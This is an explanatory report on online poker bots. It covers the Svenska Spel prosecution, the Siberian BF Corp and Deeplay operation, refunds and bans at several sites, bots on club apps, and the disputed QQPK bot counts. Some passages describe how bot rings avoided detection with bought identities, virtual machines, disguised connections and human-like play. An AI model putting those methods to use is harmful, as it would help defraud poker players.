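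A district court convicted the five of serious fraud in December 2014 and gave them probation. Both sides appealed, and the Court of Appeal acquitted all five. It found that using the bot was misleading, but that prosecutors had not proved the harm or gain that fraud requires, according to Card Player's *Swedish Court Overturns Poker Bot Convictions*. The court thought opponents' chances were no worse against the software than against the men themselves.

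That conclusion relied partly on the defendants' own statement that the bot played worse than they did. They had an obvious reason to say so, and experts could not properly test the claim because the source code was missing. Even if it was true, the bot could have earned more than its makers by playing more hands, which the court did not consider when it compared the players' chances in a given game. A person who wins 5 bb/100 over 400 hands a day makes 20 big blinds, while a bot that wins 1 bb/100 over 4,000 hands makes 40.

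More than 25,000 players got back about $450,000, a quarter of the reported winnings. That is an average of at most $18 each, which helps explain why so few noticed anything wrong. The frozen accounts held only $108,000, so most of the refund must have come from elsewhere.

### Weak opponents and long hours

The published figures mix winnings with refunds and seized balances. None of the reports gives an amount for rakeback or bonuses.

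| Case | Won in play | Seized or repaid | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur's bot, 2008 | About $480 in its last month; no total published | Balance seized, amount unknown | PokerStars, as far as Mazur could tell |
| Ten PokerStars accounts, 2010 | More than $57,000 | More than $57,000 repaid | A player, though PokerStars said it was already investigating |
| Shanky customers at Full Tilt, 2010 | Unknown | More than $50,000 seized, by the seller's estimate | Full Tilt |
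| Svenska Spel accounts, 2013 | More than $1.8 million, possibly including rewards | About $450,000 repaid | A player |

In the cases with enough detail to judge, profit depended more on weak opponents and long hours than on strong play. Mazur's bot played at an intermediate level, and the PokerStars bots had a bluff that anyone could have beaten by raising. Mazur thought most bots could not compete on skill and made up for it by playing a huge number of hands.

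Volume only helps a bot that is already winning, however. One that loses 1 bb/100 after rake loses faster if it plays all day, and if Billings was right, most bots lost. To profit, a bot had to beat its opponents by more than the rake, which did not take expert play at low stakes. These figures also come mostly from bots that sites caught. A stronger bot that played fewer hands might have escaped notice, and its winnings would not be included.

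## The Siberian bot company

The hobbyists who ran bots in the 2000s supplied their own program, account, deposit and time. A group from Omsk, a Siberian city near the border with Kazakhstan, split those jobs among many people and charged for the program. Poker players call the group Bot Farm Corporation, or BF Corp.

Most of what outsiders know about BF Corp comes from a year-long investigation by Kit Chellel, which Bloomberg published in September 2024. He drew on leaked emails and internal documents and met three of the founders. Other outlets summarized his article or interviewed him, so their reports do not independently confirm his findings.

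### From a dormitory to a program

The founders studied mathematics, physics and economics. They took up online poker during its boom in the 2000s because it could pay more than many of them could expect to earn in Russia, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. They borrowed money from their parents and staked friends, funding their play in return for a share of the profits.

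An excerpt from the investigation in Longreads describes practice games with dried pasta for chips, in which only the winner got a meal. A university lecturer taught the students probability theory off the books, and others taught them game theory. Within a year or two, about 50 students were coming to the dormitory every evening to play through the night. Their opponents included Americans who had logged on after work and saw only each student's nickname and cartoon picture.

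Staking many players reduces the effect of luck, as running many bots does, but with staking, a student had to play every extra hand.

Within a few years, software had replaced the students. Chellel's article, which Card Player quotes, describes a program that used a three-terabyte database of past games to find the best move and exploit particular opponents' habits. The founders and a few friends first ran it themselves, day and night. That let them play thousands of games a day instead of a few hundred, Chellel told Bloomberg. The group absorbed rivals in the region, brought in professional players and found outside investors, including a local property developer.

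### How good the program was

The founders called their program "the brain" and entered it in competitions as Neo. According to PokerNews' *Behind the Curtain*, Chellel wrote that by 2012 it was the most advanced poker software in the world and made money on every major site. The presenter of Bloomberg's podcast said it beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in 2012 and 2013, but the competition results are less impressive than these accounts suggest.

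The Annual Computer Poker Competition had three games: two-player limit, two-player no-limit and three-player limit. Each game had two titles. One went to the program that won the most chips in total, which rewarded taking a lot from weak opponents. The other went to the last program left after the organizers eliminated the rest one by one for their losses, which rewarded being hard to beat. In 2012 Alberta's program Hyperborean won three of the six titles, a hobbyist's program called Slumbot won two and an Australian program called Little.Rock won one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

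Neo won none of them. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* reports that it lost 1.1 bb/100 at three-player limit, while Hyperborean won 2.8. The margin of error was 0.5 for each, so luck does not explain the gap.

Neo won its only title in 2013, at two-player limit under the elimination rule, with Hyperborean second. Its only top-three finish at two-player no-limit was in 2012, when it came third under the elimination rule behind Hyperborean and Carnegie Mellon's program. Neo was among the strongest programs of its day, but it was not clearly ahead of the universities' programs. The competition listed it as an entry from Spain, and its link to Omsk rests on the name given in reports of Chellel's investigation.

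Results against other programs are weak evidence of what Neo could win from people. Neo learned to model opponents from millions of hands played by real people and adjusted its style to beat them, according to a description that seems to come from its developers, on the *Neo Poker Bot* page of the business directory parsers.vc. Nobody has verified this, but it fits Chellel's account of the database.

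A program built that way could lose to Hyperborean and still win more from recreational players than Hyperborean did. Similarly, at no-limit in 2012, Hyperborean did not lose a match, but Little.Rock won more chips in total because it took so many from the weakest entries.

Strong bots were also becoming cheaper to build. Eric Jackson, a hobbyist, developed Slumbot using low-end machines and four months of computation, and it beat Alberta's supercomputer-built program at two-player limit poker. A company that offered only a strong strategy would probably have faced competitors soon.

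In an interview with Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry (2024), *Poker bots have invaded online gambling*, Chellel claimed that current bots play "mathematically perfect poker", beyond the best professionals who ever lived. BF Corp has not published a win rate or any match against professionals, and even an equilibrium strategy can lose at a table of six. The better evidence that its program made money is that other people agreed to build businesses around it.

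### The franchise

The founders offered the program to anyone willing to run a bot farm and share the winnings. BF Corp supplied different versions for high and low stakes and for other kinds of poker, such as Omaha (usually four hole cards per player) and five-card stud (no shared cards). The partners rented offices and computers and hired staff to operate the software. According to Card Player, they also needed hundreds of real people to open accounts and show identity documents if a site asked. No published source gives the founders' share of the winnings.

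The arrangement let the founders expand without renting more offices themselves, since copying the program cost almost nothing. It probably also limited their losses from bans. When a site closed an account and seized the balance, the partner who had funded the account would normally bear the loss, while the founders lost only their share of its future winnings.

A hypothetical bot that wins 2 big blinds per 100 hands after rake, at tables with a $1 big blind, would earn an average of $80 a day if it played 4,000 hands a day, or about $29,000 a year. A partner who wants to win $1 million a year would need about 34 such accounts, all playing every day.

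Each account also needs a sizable deposit to cover losses. Luck typically moves the result of 4,000 hands by about $630 in either direction (100 big blinds times the square root of 40), so an account with an average profit of $80 will often lose several hundred dollars in a day. The poker site holds the deposit and can seize it.

### What better play could not replace

The program replaced the students' skill and most of their time at the screen, but each account still had to belong to somebody with identity documents. In the example, a bot that won 4 bb/100 instead of 2 would only halve the number of accounts a partner needed. Replacing an account that a site had closed also meant finding another person. The Swedish group that played on Svenska Spel had the same problem and paid people a commission for the use of their names.

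The business also needed money. The students started with loans from their parents, and the later business had outside investors. Winnings can eventually fund expansion, but someone must first cover the deposits and rent. Chellel describes software that connected to poker sites automatically and needed little supervision, but the partners still hired people to run it.

BF Corp needed records of hands that real people had played, because a program that only plays against itself can't learn that a particular opponent calls too often. A newcomer with an equally good algorithm would have had to collect or buy similar records.

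The bots also had to avoid attention. Chellel told PokerNews that it isn't difficult to get software that plays almost unbeatable poker. He thinks the hard part is making a bot that "wins just enough and looks like a human", and he considers this the founders' real skill. Better software helps with this, but the founders also had to know what each site would notice, and they probably learned much of this by losing accounts.

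### Ten million dollars a year

At one point the company was making $10 million a year by selling individual players access to its system, according to leaked emails and documents that Card Player describes. This figure is the company's revenue before paying programmers and other staff, and it excludes the winnings customers kept. It is unclear which year the figure refers to, and whether it includes partners' payments from their winnings or only access fees.

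The customers' own winnings could have been much larger. If the whole $10 million had been a half share of the profits, the bots would have won $20 million, which would take about 685 accounts like the one in the example. At a one-fifth share, they would have won $50 million with about 1,700 accounts. Both shares are guesses, and without the real one, nobody can work out from the $10 million how much other players lost.

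BF Corp's income of $10 million was equivalent to about 0.3% of the poker sites' combined revenue, which Chellel estimates at about $3 billion a year. The comparison is rough because his estimate dates from 2024 and the $10 million figure may be much older. BF Corp collected more than five times the $1.8 million that the Svenska Spel accounts reportedly won in a year.

### From evading the sites to supplying them

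Players who kept losing "over and over in robotic fashion" complained to the sites, Chellel told Bloomberg, and operators began to see bots as a threat to their business. By 2015 the sites were using software to find them. BF Corp responded by hiring programmers to make its bots behave more like human players.

The group had also planned to sell its software for poker training, but the product never came out. It advertised the product using the name of Chris Moneymaker, an accountant from Tennessee whose victory at the 2003 World Series of Poker helped start the online boom. Moneymaker says he neither knew about this nor approved it, according to Card Player.

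Eventually the founders gave up the franchise and sold the bot to anyone who wanted it. Neither the podcast nor the summaries of the article give a date for the change. A seller who charges a fixed price gets paid whether or not the buyer wins, and does not have to check each partner's winnings. But he has less reason to limit the number of copies he sells, and copies that meet at the same table cannot all make money from each other. Chellel wrote that the founders "show little interest" in who uses their bots or how.

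In 2020 the group expanded into private online poker clubs. A new company, Deeplay, started the same year, with offices in Novosibirsk and St. Petersburg. It makes bots for operators instead of players. Chellel told Ryssdal and colleagues that the same group from Siberia has used several names over the years, including Deeplay. Deeplay's products include liquidity bots, which keep tables busy with the operator's consent.

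Deeplay calls its bots "robot animators". Its home page, *International team of developers, designers and solution architects*, advertises them for poker, bridge, mahjong and preference, a card game popular in Russia. Deeplay says they are meant to help non-professional players lose less, enjoy the game more and keep playing longer. The page was still advertising the bots in December 2025, more than a year after Chellel's investigation.

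Selling to operators removes several problems that the franchise had passed to its partners. A bot that runs with the operator's consent does not need a stranger's identity documents, and the operator has no reason to ban it or seize its balance. It only has to seem human to the other players. Deeplay still recruits students, and its home page mentions an internship and sponsorship of university faculties.

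### The founders and their critics

For years the founders refused to meet journalists. After several months, Chellel persuaded three of them to talk to him. They met in Yerevan, Armenia, because the war in Ukraine kept him out of Russia and made it hard for them to travel to Europe. They told him they wanted a more public role and hoped to help solve the problem.

When Chellel asked the bot makers whether they had changed the game they loved, one replied that they were in "a capitalism game". Chellel told Bloomberg their reasoning was that they had not created online poker and were only working within its limits. He assumed they would add that somebody else would have built the bots if they hadn't.

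Other people did build bots, as the Shanky and Svenska Spel cases show, so online poker would have had them without BF Corp. The claim about working within the game's limits is much weaker, because poker sites banned bots and the partners used other people's accounts to get around the ban.

Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) quotes Chellel as writing that the rest of the poker community treats the group as "pariahs". He reports that hobbyists are tired of losing and are leaving, which threatens the professionals and sites that depend on their money. Moneymaker told him that the game might not exist in a few years unless somebody got bots under control, though it still exists two years after the article.

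Chellel also mentioned data showing that beginners soon give up because they lose so often, but he gave no figures in his interview with Ryssdal and colleagues. Such data would not show how much of this is due to bots, because the best human players now train with software too, and losing to one of them may discourage a beginner just as much.

A losing player usually can't tell whether he lost to a bot or to bad luck. Chellel's podcast opens with a Russian professional who lost about $20,000 to a rival in a few hundred hands and suspected him of using a bot. Over 400 hands, luck alone typically moves a result by about 200 big blinds, which would be $20,000 at a $100 big blind. The podcast doesn't give the stakes or any proof that the rival cheated.

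Chellel told PokerNews that he asked almost everyone he met in poker about bots, and they said they knew about the bots but did not worry. He thinks the sites also have a reason to tolerate some bots, because every account that plays earns them money.

The founders agree that poker must stop losing its hobbyists. "We need to make a new game," one of them told Chellel. They propose to match people with opponents of similar skill, which would protect newcomers from experts and from the strongest bots. But evenly matched players win nothing from each other on average, and all of them pay rake. Hobbyists would lose more slowly, and a larger share of their losses would go to the operators, who are Deeplay's customers.

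## Account closures and refunds at large sites

By 2019 several poker sites had begun to publish how many bot accounts they had closed and how much money they had returned to players. *Show us your stats* (2019), a post by the managing director of poker at the software company Microgaming, explains that operators had kept quiet until then because no site catches every cheat, and they expected players to criticize the failures and ignore the successes.

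Companies still choose which figures to release. A large number of closures may mean that a site is good at finding bots or that it has many of them. Refunds are also hard to interpret because the amount a site returns can be far above or below what the bots won.

### partypoker and 888poker

In April 2019 partypoker announced that it had removed 277 bot accounts and redistributed $735,000 to players, according to Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019). Former professionals had taught its fraud team to spot suspicious play. Patrick Leonard, a professional who represented the site, said this would not have been possible two years earlier.

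Partypoker ran separate global and European sites and reported figures for each. In one batch, it closed 39 global and 55 European accounts and seized $143,908 and €34,000, according to GGB News' *PartyPoker Closes 94 ‘Bot’ Accounts*. In another, it closed 50 global and seven European accounts, seized $13,976 and €1,490, and redistributed all the money, according to GGB News' *Partypoker Continues Bot Crackdown*.

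Player reports led to 15 of the 94 seizures in the first of these batches, so partypoker's staff probably found most of the others. *What Does PartyPoker Do To Catch and Stop Cheaters?* describes how Juha Pasanen, the head of partypoker's team, noticed groups of accounts with almost identical styles around 2014, when he was a professional cash-game player. He and his friends reported the accounts, which then disappeared from the tables. Partypoker hired him in 2017, much as PokerStars had hired Bryan Taylor after the 2010 case.

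888poker refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers in 2023, an average of about $89 each, and closed 161 accounts, according to Vixio's *News In Brief* (2024). Vixio describes all 161 as bot accounts, but iGaming Suppliers' *888poker recovers over $350,000 for players who lost to AI bots* says they used "AI bots or RTA", so some may have belonged to people who played their own hands with software advice. The site credited better detection, tips from players and outside advisers who analyze hand histories.

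888poker said it had refunded more than $1.2 million since 2021. It must therefore have returned at least $837,000 in 2021 and 2022 together, or about $420,000 a year, which is more than it returned in 2023. It had announced some of these refunds in early 2022, when Gaming Intelligence (2022) reported refunds of $80,858 to 1,390 players in the first few months of the year, an average of $58 each. The lower total in 2023 could mean that fewer bots were playing, that the site caught them sooner, or that more of them escaped detection.

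### Dollars per closed account

Dividing the money by the number of accounts gives very different averages, even at the same site:

| Operator and batch | Accounts closed | Seized or returned | Per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| partypoker, announced April 2019 | 277 | $735,000 | $2,653 |
| partypoker, batch of 94, global site | 39 | $143,908 | $3,690 |
| partypoker, batch of 94, European site | 55 | €34,000 | €618 |
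| partypoker, batch of 57, global site | 50 | $13,976 | $280 |
| partypoker, batch of 57, European site | 7 | €1,490 | €213 |
| 888poker, 2023 | 161 | $362,893 | $2,254 |

These averages don't measure the bots' profits, because a site can seize only the money still in an account and not what the owner has already withdrawn. If an owner withdraws often, the site can seize little even when the bot has won a lot.

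An account balance also includes the owner's deposits. Someone who deposits $1,000 and loses $600 before the site catches him still adds $400 to the total, even though his bot lost money. Such cases may be common if Billings, the former Full Tilt analyst, was right that most bots lost money.

A bot that earns $80 a day, like the one in the BF Corp example, would need four weeks to win 888poker's average of $2,254 and three and a half days to win partypoker's lowest dollar average of $280. The bots in that partypoker batch may have won very little, partypoker may have caught them early, or their owners may have withdrawn often.

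The averages also leave out every bot that a site missed. Patrickson reports that QQPK, a poker site, banned 724 accounts in October 2026 after players flagged 2,587. Shortgo's *Poker bots dominate* cites outside analysts who estimate that a site with the same number of bans had about 12,000 bots.

### How a site can divide the money

A site has a complete record of every hand, so it can work out how much each player lost to a bot. Deciding how much of that loss to repay is harder. The following examples are hypothetical and do not describe any operator's actual rules.

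If a bot wins 2 big blinds per 100 hands in heads-up cash games with a $1 big blind, it makes an average of $8 from each opponent over 400 hands, or $800 from 100 opponents. But luck typically moves the result of 400 hands by about $200, so almost half of the opponents finish ahead. On average, the losing opponents lose a total of about $8,400, and the others win about $7,600 from the bot.

If the site repaid every loser in full, it would pay out more than ten times the $800 the bot had made. If it shared out only the $800, each loser would get back less than 10% of their losses. Many of these players would also have lost to an honest opponent of the same strength, or because of bad cards. The site could instead pay all 100 opponents $8 each, the bot's average gain per opponent, but then a player who had lost $300 would get the same amount as one who had won $300.

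At a six-player table, the site also has to decide whose money the bot won when several people put chips into the same pot. The rake adds to the difference between the players' losses and the bot's profit. If two players each put $50 into a pot and the site takes $3, the loser is down $50 but the winner is up only $47.

In a tournament, the site can remove the bot from the final standings and move everyone below it up one place. Suppose the prizes are $500, $300 and $200, and a bot finishes first. The second-place player received $300 but should have received $500, and so is owed $200. The third-place player is owed $100, and the fourth-place player, who won nothing, is owed $200. These payments add up to $500, the amount of the bot's prize.

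Under this rule, players the bot eliminated before they reached the prizes get nothing. One of them might have won the tournament without the bot, but nobody can know which one. The site could refund their entry fees instead, but that would cost more than the bot's prize if the bot had eliminated enough players.

A site that repays only what it seizes therefore often repays players less than they lost, especially if the bot's owner has already withdrawn his winnings. To repay more, the site has to use other money, as Svenska Spel apparently did.

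### Seizure and the law

Licensed sites may also have to return some of a cheat's money. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Administrative Clarification Regarding Player Funds Confiscations* (2024) sets out a procedure that begins with a fraud report and allows for a hold by the State Police. The operator must notify the player, who has 30 days to appeal to the board. The operator may confiscate the funds once 45 days have passed since the notice, but must return any money the player deposited.

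In the board's example, an account holds $10,000, of which $4,000 came from deposits, and the site may keep at most the other $6,000. A bot operator caught in Pennsylvania therefore loses the winnings left in his account but gets back the deposits still in it, which he can use to start again elsewhere. The rule also protects an innocent player's deposits if the site makes a mistake.

A site can close an account on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict. ACR Poker, formerly Americas Cardroom, banned eight accounts for collusion after players supplied information. It banned another 25 as a precaution because of suspicious activity and links to the eight. A count of banned accounts can therefore include accounts the site only suspects of cheating.

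A criminal court may also require proof of harm or gain, which a site doesn't need. The Svenska Spel prosecution failed for lack of such proof. A refund is poor evidence of either harm or gain. In the cash-game example, the bot gained $800, while its losing opponents lost a combined $8,400, mostly because of luck.

### Accusations at Americas Cardroom and WPT Global

Players and operators have also disagreed publicly about how many bots a site had. In 2024, TylerRM, a user of the Two Plus Two forum, alleged that a bot farm had taken nearly $10 million from players at Americas Cardroom, according to the Pokerrrr App blog. The poker site's chief executive, Phil Nagy, replied that his security team had already reviewed all 368 players in question and cleared more than half.

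If all 368 accounts together won the $10 million, they averaged about $27,000 each. If Nagy is right, at most 183 of them could be bots, and those would have had to win about $55,000 each to reach $10 million. The bots' total would probably be lower, because it would exclude the winnings of the players he cleared.

Neither claim is easy to check. Players can compare results and betting patterns but cannot see which accounts share a device or a payment method. A search for accounts that win and play alike may also flag honest professionals who have studied the same solver's strategy. The site has better records, but it has a commercial reason to find fewer bots, and outsiders cannot repeat its review.

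A similar dispute at WPT Global, another large site, began when a Two Plus Two user called bob19123 identified more than 130 suspected bot accounts over four months and repeatedly sent evidence to the security team, according to *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025). WPT Global eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds.

WPT Global paid him an "integrity reward" of about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 for 130 accounts, but did not reimburse his own losses. He published his account in June 2025, after months without an answer on how many accounts the site had banned or when it would pay refunds. A WPT Global representative who posted as Jack confirmed that the site had banned bots and wrote that refunds typically take three months or more.

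Jack also claimed to have evidence that Hand2Note, which makes tracking software, had worked with Deeplay, the Siberian bot company, to collect data, train bots and run them in online games. The allegation comes from a site defending itself against complaints, and Brzozowski's report does not include the evidence.

WPT Global had explained a year earlier why it did not publish figures on bans. In *An Inside Look on How WPT Global and A5 Labs Ensure Game Integrity*, a representative said that the site shared its players with other operators, so publishing figures would affect those operators too. He said that the site was working on a way to release more. Any total would need to specify which violations it counted, since the site also acts against players who break rules without cheating anyone, for example by hiding their location with a VPN.

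Brzozowski gives no total for the funds confiscated in the WPT Global case, so players cannot tell how much of the money the site has returned or compare the case with those at partypoker and 888poker. The reward gives players little reason to investigate, since bob19123 earned about $125 a month for four months of work.

### One ring's own records

A bot ring's own records can include money its members have already withdrawn. In August 2020 someone leaked 44 gigabytes of data from a group that ran bots on 50 poker sites. According to SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?*, the records covered 60,000 sessions, $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in rakeback.

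SEON sells fraud-detection software and took its account from an article on VIP-Grinders, the affiliate site that also published Patrickson's guide. It does not identify who leaked the data or explain how anyone verified the data. If the figures are accurate, they are better evidence of profit than any refund in these cases.

The ring bought accounts from real people, along with passport photos, bank statements and proof of address. It gave each identity its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and disguised the connection so the player seemed to be near home. Employees started the programs, took screenshots and made sure the bots were working. The bots ran from nine to five, Monday to Friday, which suggests they still needed supervision.

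Most of the accounts played at tables where the usual buy-in was between $10 and $200, which normally means big blinds of $0.10 to $2. On average, a session brought in $50 in winnings and $11.25 in rakeback. An employee who supervised ten sessions a day would have brought in about $610 a day, before wages and the cost of accounts and computers.

Luck cannot explain a $3 million profit over so many sessions. Even if every session was 400 hands long with a $2 big blind, luck would typically move the total by only about $98,000. But SEON says the leak covered only a fraction of the operation, so the $3 million would overstate how well the bots usually did if the leak included mostly successful accounts or periods.

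The win rate is harder to estimate because SEON does not say how many hands a session contained. With a $1 big blind, winning $50 over 4,000 hands is 1.25 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), a modest rate for a bot. Over 1,000 hands it would be 5 bb/100, as good as a strong professional's rate.

Rakeback made up 18% of the ring's combined winnings and rakeback. If the $3 million is net of rake and losing sessions, the bots would have been profitable without any rewards from the sites.

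Winnings and rakeback averaged $73,500 per site across the 50 sites. Each operator could see only its own share, and could seize only the part the ring had not yet withdrawn.

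## Bots in private club apps and on Asian-facing sites

Partypoker and 888poker could refund players because, on each site, one company dealt the cards, took the rake and held the money. On a private club app, different people do these jobs, and some of them may want bots at the tables.

### How club apps handle money

PPPoker, PokerBros, ClubGG and Suprema are mobile apps on which private clubs run poker games. Details vary by app, but usually the app company supplies the software that deals the cards and keeps score, the club's owner opens tables and admits members, and agents recruit members, take their deposits and pay out their winnings. Clubs can also join a union, which pools their members at shared tables because few clubs can fill their own at every hour.

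Chips in the app typically have no official cash value. When a club plays for money, its agents sell the chips and buy them back outside the app. Suppose Ana loses to Ben, who belongs to another club in the same union:

1. Ana pays her agent $500 and receives 500 chips.
2. She loses 300 chips at a union table. Ben wins 280 of them, and the other 20 are rake.
3. Ana returns her last 200 chips for $200. Her club still has $300 of her money.
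4. When the union settles accounts between its clubs, Ana's club sends $280 to Ben's club, which pays Ben. The clubs, agents and union divide the $20 rake.

The app company has a record of every hand Ben played, but it never held Ana's money. If Ben turns out to be a bot, her best chance of a refund is before the clubs settle, while her club still has the $300. After that, somebody would have to recover the money from Ben or pay her out of their own income.

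| Party | Usual source of income | What it can do about a bot | What it could refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | Fees and sales of virtual items | Close the account | None of the deposits, since it holds none |
| Union | A fee or a share of the rake | Bar the account, or expel its club | Money not yet settled between clubs |
| Club | A share of its members' rake | Remove the member and withhold payment | Money it still holds |
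| Agent | Commission on the rake of players he recruited | Refuse to deal with the player | Deposits he has not passed on |

A licensed site has all these powers and duties in one business. AGCO's *Collusion and Cheating*, part of the standards set by the gambling regulator in Ontario, Canada, requires operators to investigate players' complaints of cheating and to explain to anyone who asks how they recover funds. AGCO also requires gaming systems to keep the records needed for an investigation. On a club app, the business with the records and the business with the money may be in different countries, and a club without a licence has no regulator to make it pay anyone.

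### Liquidity bots

Liquidity bots, such as those Deeplay sells, keep tables busy with the consent of the club or operator. Chellel told Bloomberg that some private poker clubs were "actively inviting bots" for this purpose. The bots in the earlier cases, by contrast, had to hide from the site.

In a hypothetical example of what a club could earn, two people log on at 3 a.m., too few for the game they want, so the club adds three of its own bots. The five play 70 hands an hour with a $1 big blind, and the rake averages $1 a hand.

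If the bots play exactly as well as the people, each loses an average of $14 an hour to the rake. The club collects $70, but $42 of that comes from its own bots, so it nets $28 from a game that would not have run without them.

If each bot instead wins 5 bb/100 after rake, the three together win $10.50 an hour. The two people pay for those winnings and the entire rake, so they lose about $40 an hour each, and the club earns about $80.

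Someone who sits down with $200 would last about 14 hours against the equal bots and only five against the stronger ones. The club gets his $200 either way, so if he spends a fixed amount on poker each month, the stronger bots earn it nothing extra from him. With the stronger bots, the club gets the money sooner but risks losing him as a customer.

The club could also make its bots play badly. If each bot lost $21 an hour, the two people would lose only $3.50 each, and the club would still make $7. A club can therefore secretly control how quickly its customers lose by choosing how well its bots play.

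These bots are useful partly because players don't know about them. Players want to face other humans, Chellel told Ryssdal and colleagues, so a table openly filled with bots would attract fewer players. Britain's rule that operators must disclose their own bots would therefore remove much of the benefit of using them.

Several bots with one owner could also cheat by sharing their hole cards. A bot that knows only its own cards has 1,225 possible hands to consider for an opponent, and knowing two other bots' cards rules out 190 of them. Chellel does not accuse the clubs of this, but a player has no way to check. Ontario's standards require a mechanism that stops one player from taking more than one seat at a table.

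### Why one club may invite what hurts the others

A club may also admit bots owned by someone else. This can be attractive in a union, because the bot's club earns rake while other clubs' members take most of the losses.

If the bot earns $80 a day, like the one in the BF Corp example, after paying $200 in rake, its opponents lose $280 a day to it, not counting the rake they pay. If the club receives half of the rake its members pay, it earns $100 a day from the bot. If the club has one in ten of the union's players, its members lose about $28 of the $280.

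Every club in the union has the same reason to admit a bot. If they all do, each club's members also lose to the other clubs' bots, and recreational players run out of money faster. The union could ban bots, but it would also lose income if it takes a share of the rake.

Chellel's warning that bots drive hobbyists away supports the idea that bots eventually hurt club organizers. He told Bloomberg that Morgan Stanley analysts had called bots an existential problem for poker a few years earlier, but he did not say how many players had left a club because of them. An organizer who expects to run a club for only a few months may not care about later losses.

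The evidence for invited bots is also limited. In the Bloomberg interview, Chellel does not name the clubs, the apps they used or the sums involved. His account, based on a year of reporting, is good evidence that the practice exists, but it cannot show how common liquidity bots are on PPPoker, PokerBros, ClubGG or Suprema, or in Brazil, China or Southeast Asia. It also does not show that any of the four app companies approved them.

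### Two counts of the bots at QQPK

Much more data is available about QQPK, a standalone poker site that serves mostly Asian markets under a licence from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros. Poker Influencers' *QQPK Review*, a promotional page, dates its launch to 2024 and lists 11 ambassadors, including prominent tournament professionals. The site appeared in the industry's tracking databases only in April 2026, so outsiders had little earlier data to compare with their findings that autumn.

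The first published count came from players on the Two Plus Two forum, who reviewed about 4.18 million hand histories from July 2 to October 2, 2026, and flagged 2,587 suspicious accounts. QQPK then banned 724 accounts for automated play and serious violations of its terms. Three days later, an anonymous analyst who posts as MTT Database Review published a much higher count, according to *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026), which relies largely on a report in Deadspin.

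The analyst collected 3.78 million hand histories from three months of QQPK tournaments. Counting each player's part in a hand as one player-hand, they contained 24 million player-hands, of which the analyst attributed about 17.5 million, or 73%, to bots. The analyst estimated that about 12,000 accounts were bots and published the names of 11,469 so that others could check the work.

An average hand in this database had just over six players. If the bots were spread evenly, between four and five of the six were bots, so a person who sat down would have faced about four bots and one or two other people.

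The analyst used slightly fewer hand histories than the forum players but named more than four times as many accounts. The forum group may have used stricter criteria or looked at different games, and Mullan does not say how much the two lists overlap. Both lists also cover much the same period at the same site, so the second count is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

The 73% is a share of hands, and the share of money could be very different. If bots mostly played tournaments with small entry fees, people may still have put up most of the money. The figure also covers only the tournaments in the database. It would overstate the problem if the analyst collected a larger share of the tournaments that bots preferred than of the others.

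The 12,000 suspected bot accounts played 17.5 million hands in three months, an average of only about 1,460 hands each, or 16 a day. At 50 hands per tournament, that is fewer than 30 tournaments per account. This is far too few hands to judge whether an account wins, but enough to measure some of its habits. If an account plays a quarter of the hands it receives, 1,460 hands are enough to measure that rate to within one or two percentage points. A habit that occurs once in 50 hands would appear only about 29 times, which is too few to identify one account but enough to identify a pattern across hundreds of similar accounts.

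### The comparison with PokerStars

A filter that picks out bots may also pick out honest players. To test this, the analyst ran the same filters on a database of PokerStars tournaments of similar size and found no matches. Looser criteria also produced none. Much looser criteria matched three accounts, which looked like those of ordinary recreational players.

The result is strong evidence against a simple coincidence. Mullan does not give the number of players in the PokerStars database, but if it had contained 10,000, finding no matches would suggest that the filters wrongly flag fewer than about three honest players in 10,000. At that rate, mistakes would account for only a handful of the 11,469 names.

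This reasoning assumes that honest players at QQPK behave like those at PokerStars. But the two sites may attract different people, raise the blinds at different speeds or offer different bonuses, and any of these could change how people play. A better comparison would use another site with similar customers and tournaments.

Even a perfect comparison would show only that thousands of QQPK accounts played in a way that nobody in the PokerStars sample did. Bots are the most obvious explanation. Employees following the same charts could also produce very similar play, although filling so many seats would take a large workforce. Timing records, device data and live checks on some of the accounts would help distinguish bots from employees.

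Hundreds of the 11,469 flagged accounts had names that followed identical templates, which is further evidence that someone created accounts in bulk. But these are a small share of the total, and the templates could have another explanation. Some sites suggest names to new customers, and QQPK would know whether it did.

The PokerStars test also can't measure how many bots the filters missed. If that database contained any bots, the filters did not find them and may detect only the kind of bot that plays at QQPK. The true number of bots at QQPK could be higher or lower than the analyst's estimate.

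Mullan reports that nobody has independently verified the analyst's figures. QQPK has not denied that bots were present. As Shortgo points out, investigators need to check statistical findings like these against the site's server logs.

### Who ran the accounts

QQPK could have run the bots, knowingly tolerated somebody else's, or failed to notice them. The number of bots does not show which, because the same hands could appear in the database in each case. The forum investigators said they were not claiming proof of operator involvement.

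Nor does it settle the matter that a site benefits from bots, since it can benefit from a stranger's bots too. Suppose a tournament costs $100 plus a $10 fee and guarantees $10,000 in prizes. If only 60 people enter, the site must add $4,000 to the prizes. If 40 bots join them, the entries cover the guarantee. Assume that the bots play better than the people and win half of the prize money:

| Who enters | Site's result | People's combined result | Outside bot owner's result |
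|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | −$3,400 | +$3,400 | None |
| 60 people and 40 outside bots | +$1,000 | −$1,600 | +$600 |
| 60 people and 40 of the site's own bots | +$1,600 | −$1,600 | None |

In this example, the site is $4,400 better off with a stranger's bots than with no bots. Running its own bots would add only another $600, so it could gain most of the benefit by doing nothing. Mullan does not report whether QQPK's tournaments had guarantees of this kind.

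Running the programs would not have required the site's help either. About 130 bots playing one table each around the clock, at 60 hands an hour, would play 17.5 million hands in three months. Even if the database missed many tournaments, a modest bot farm could have played all the hands.

Getting 12,000 accounts is much harder. Earlier bot rings had to recruit people or buy accounts. An outsider who opened that many at QQPK must have found a very large supply of identities or a way past the site's checks, while a site's operator can create accounts without either.

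The high proportion of bots is also harder to explain if an outsider owned them. An outside owner pays a fee on every entry, and bots that mostly play other bots have few weak opponents to win from. Bonuses or guaranteed tournaments with too few entrants could make up for the fees, and several owners might have entered bots without knowing about each other. If the operator owned the bots, their fees would return to the operator. This is a reason to investigate QQPK's role, but nobody has published evidence that the company ran or invited the bots.

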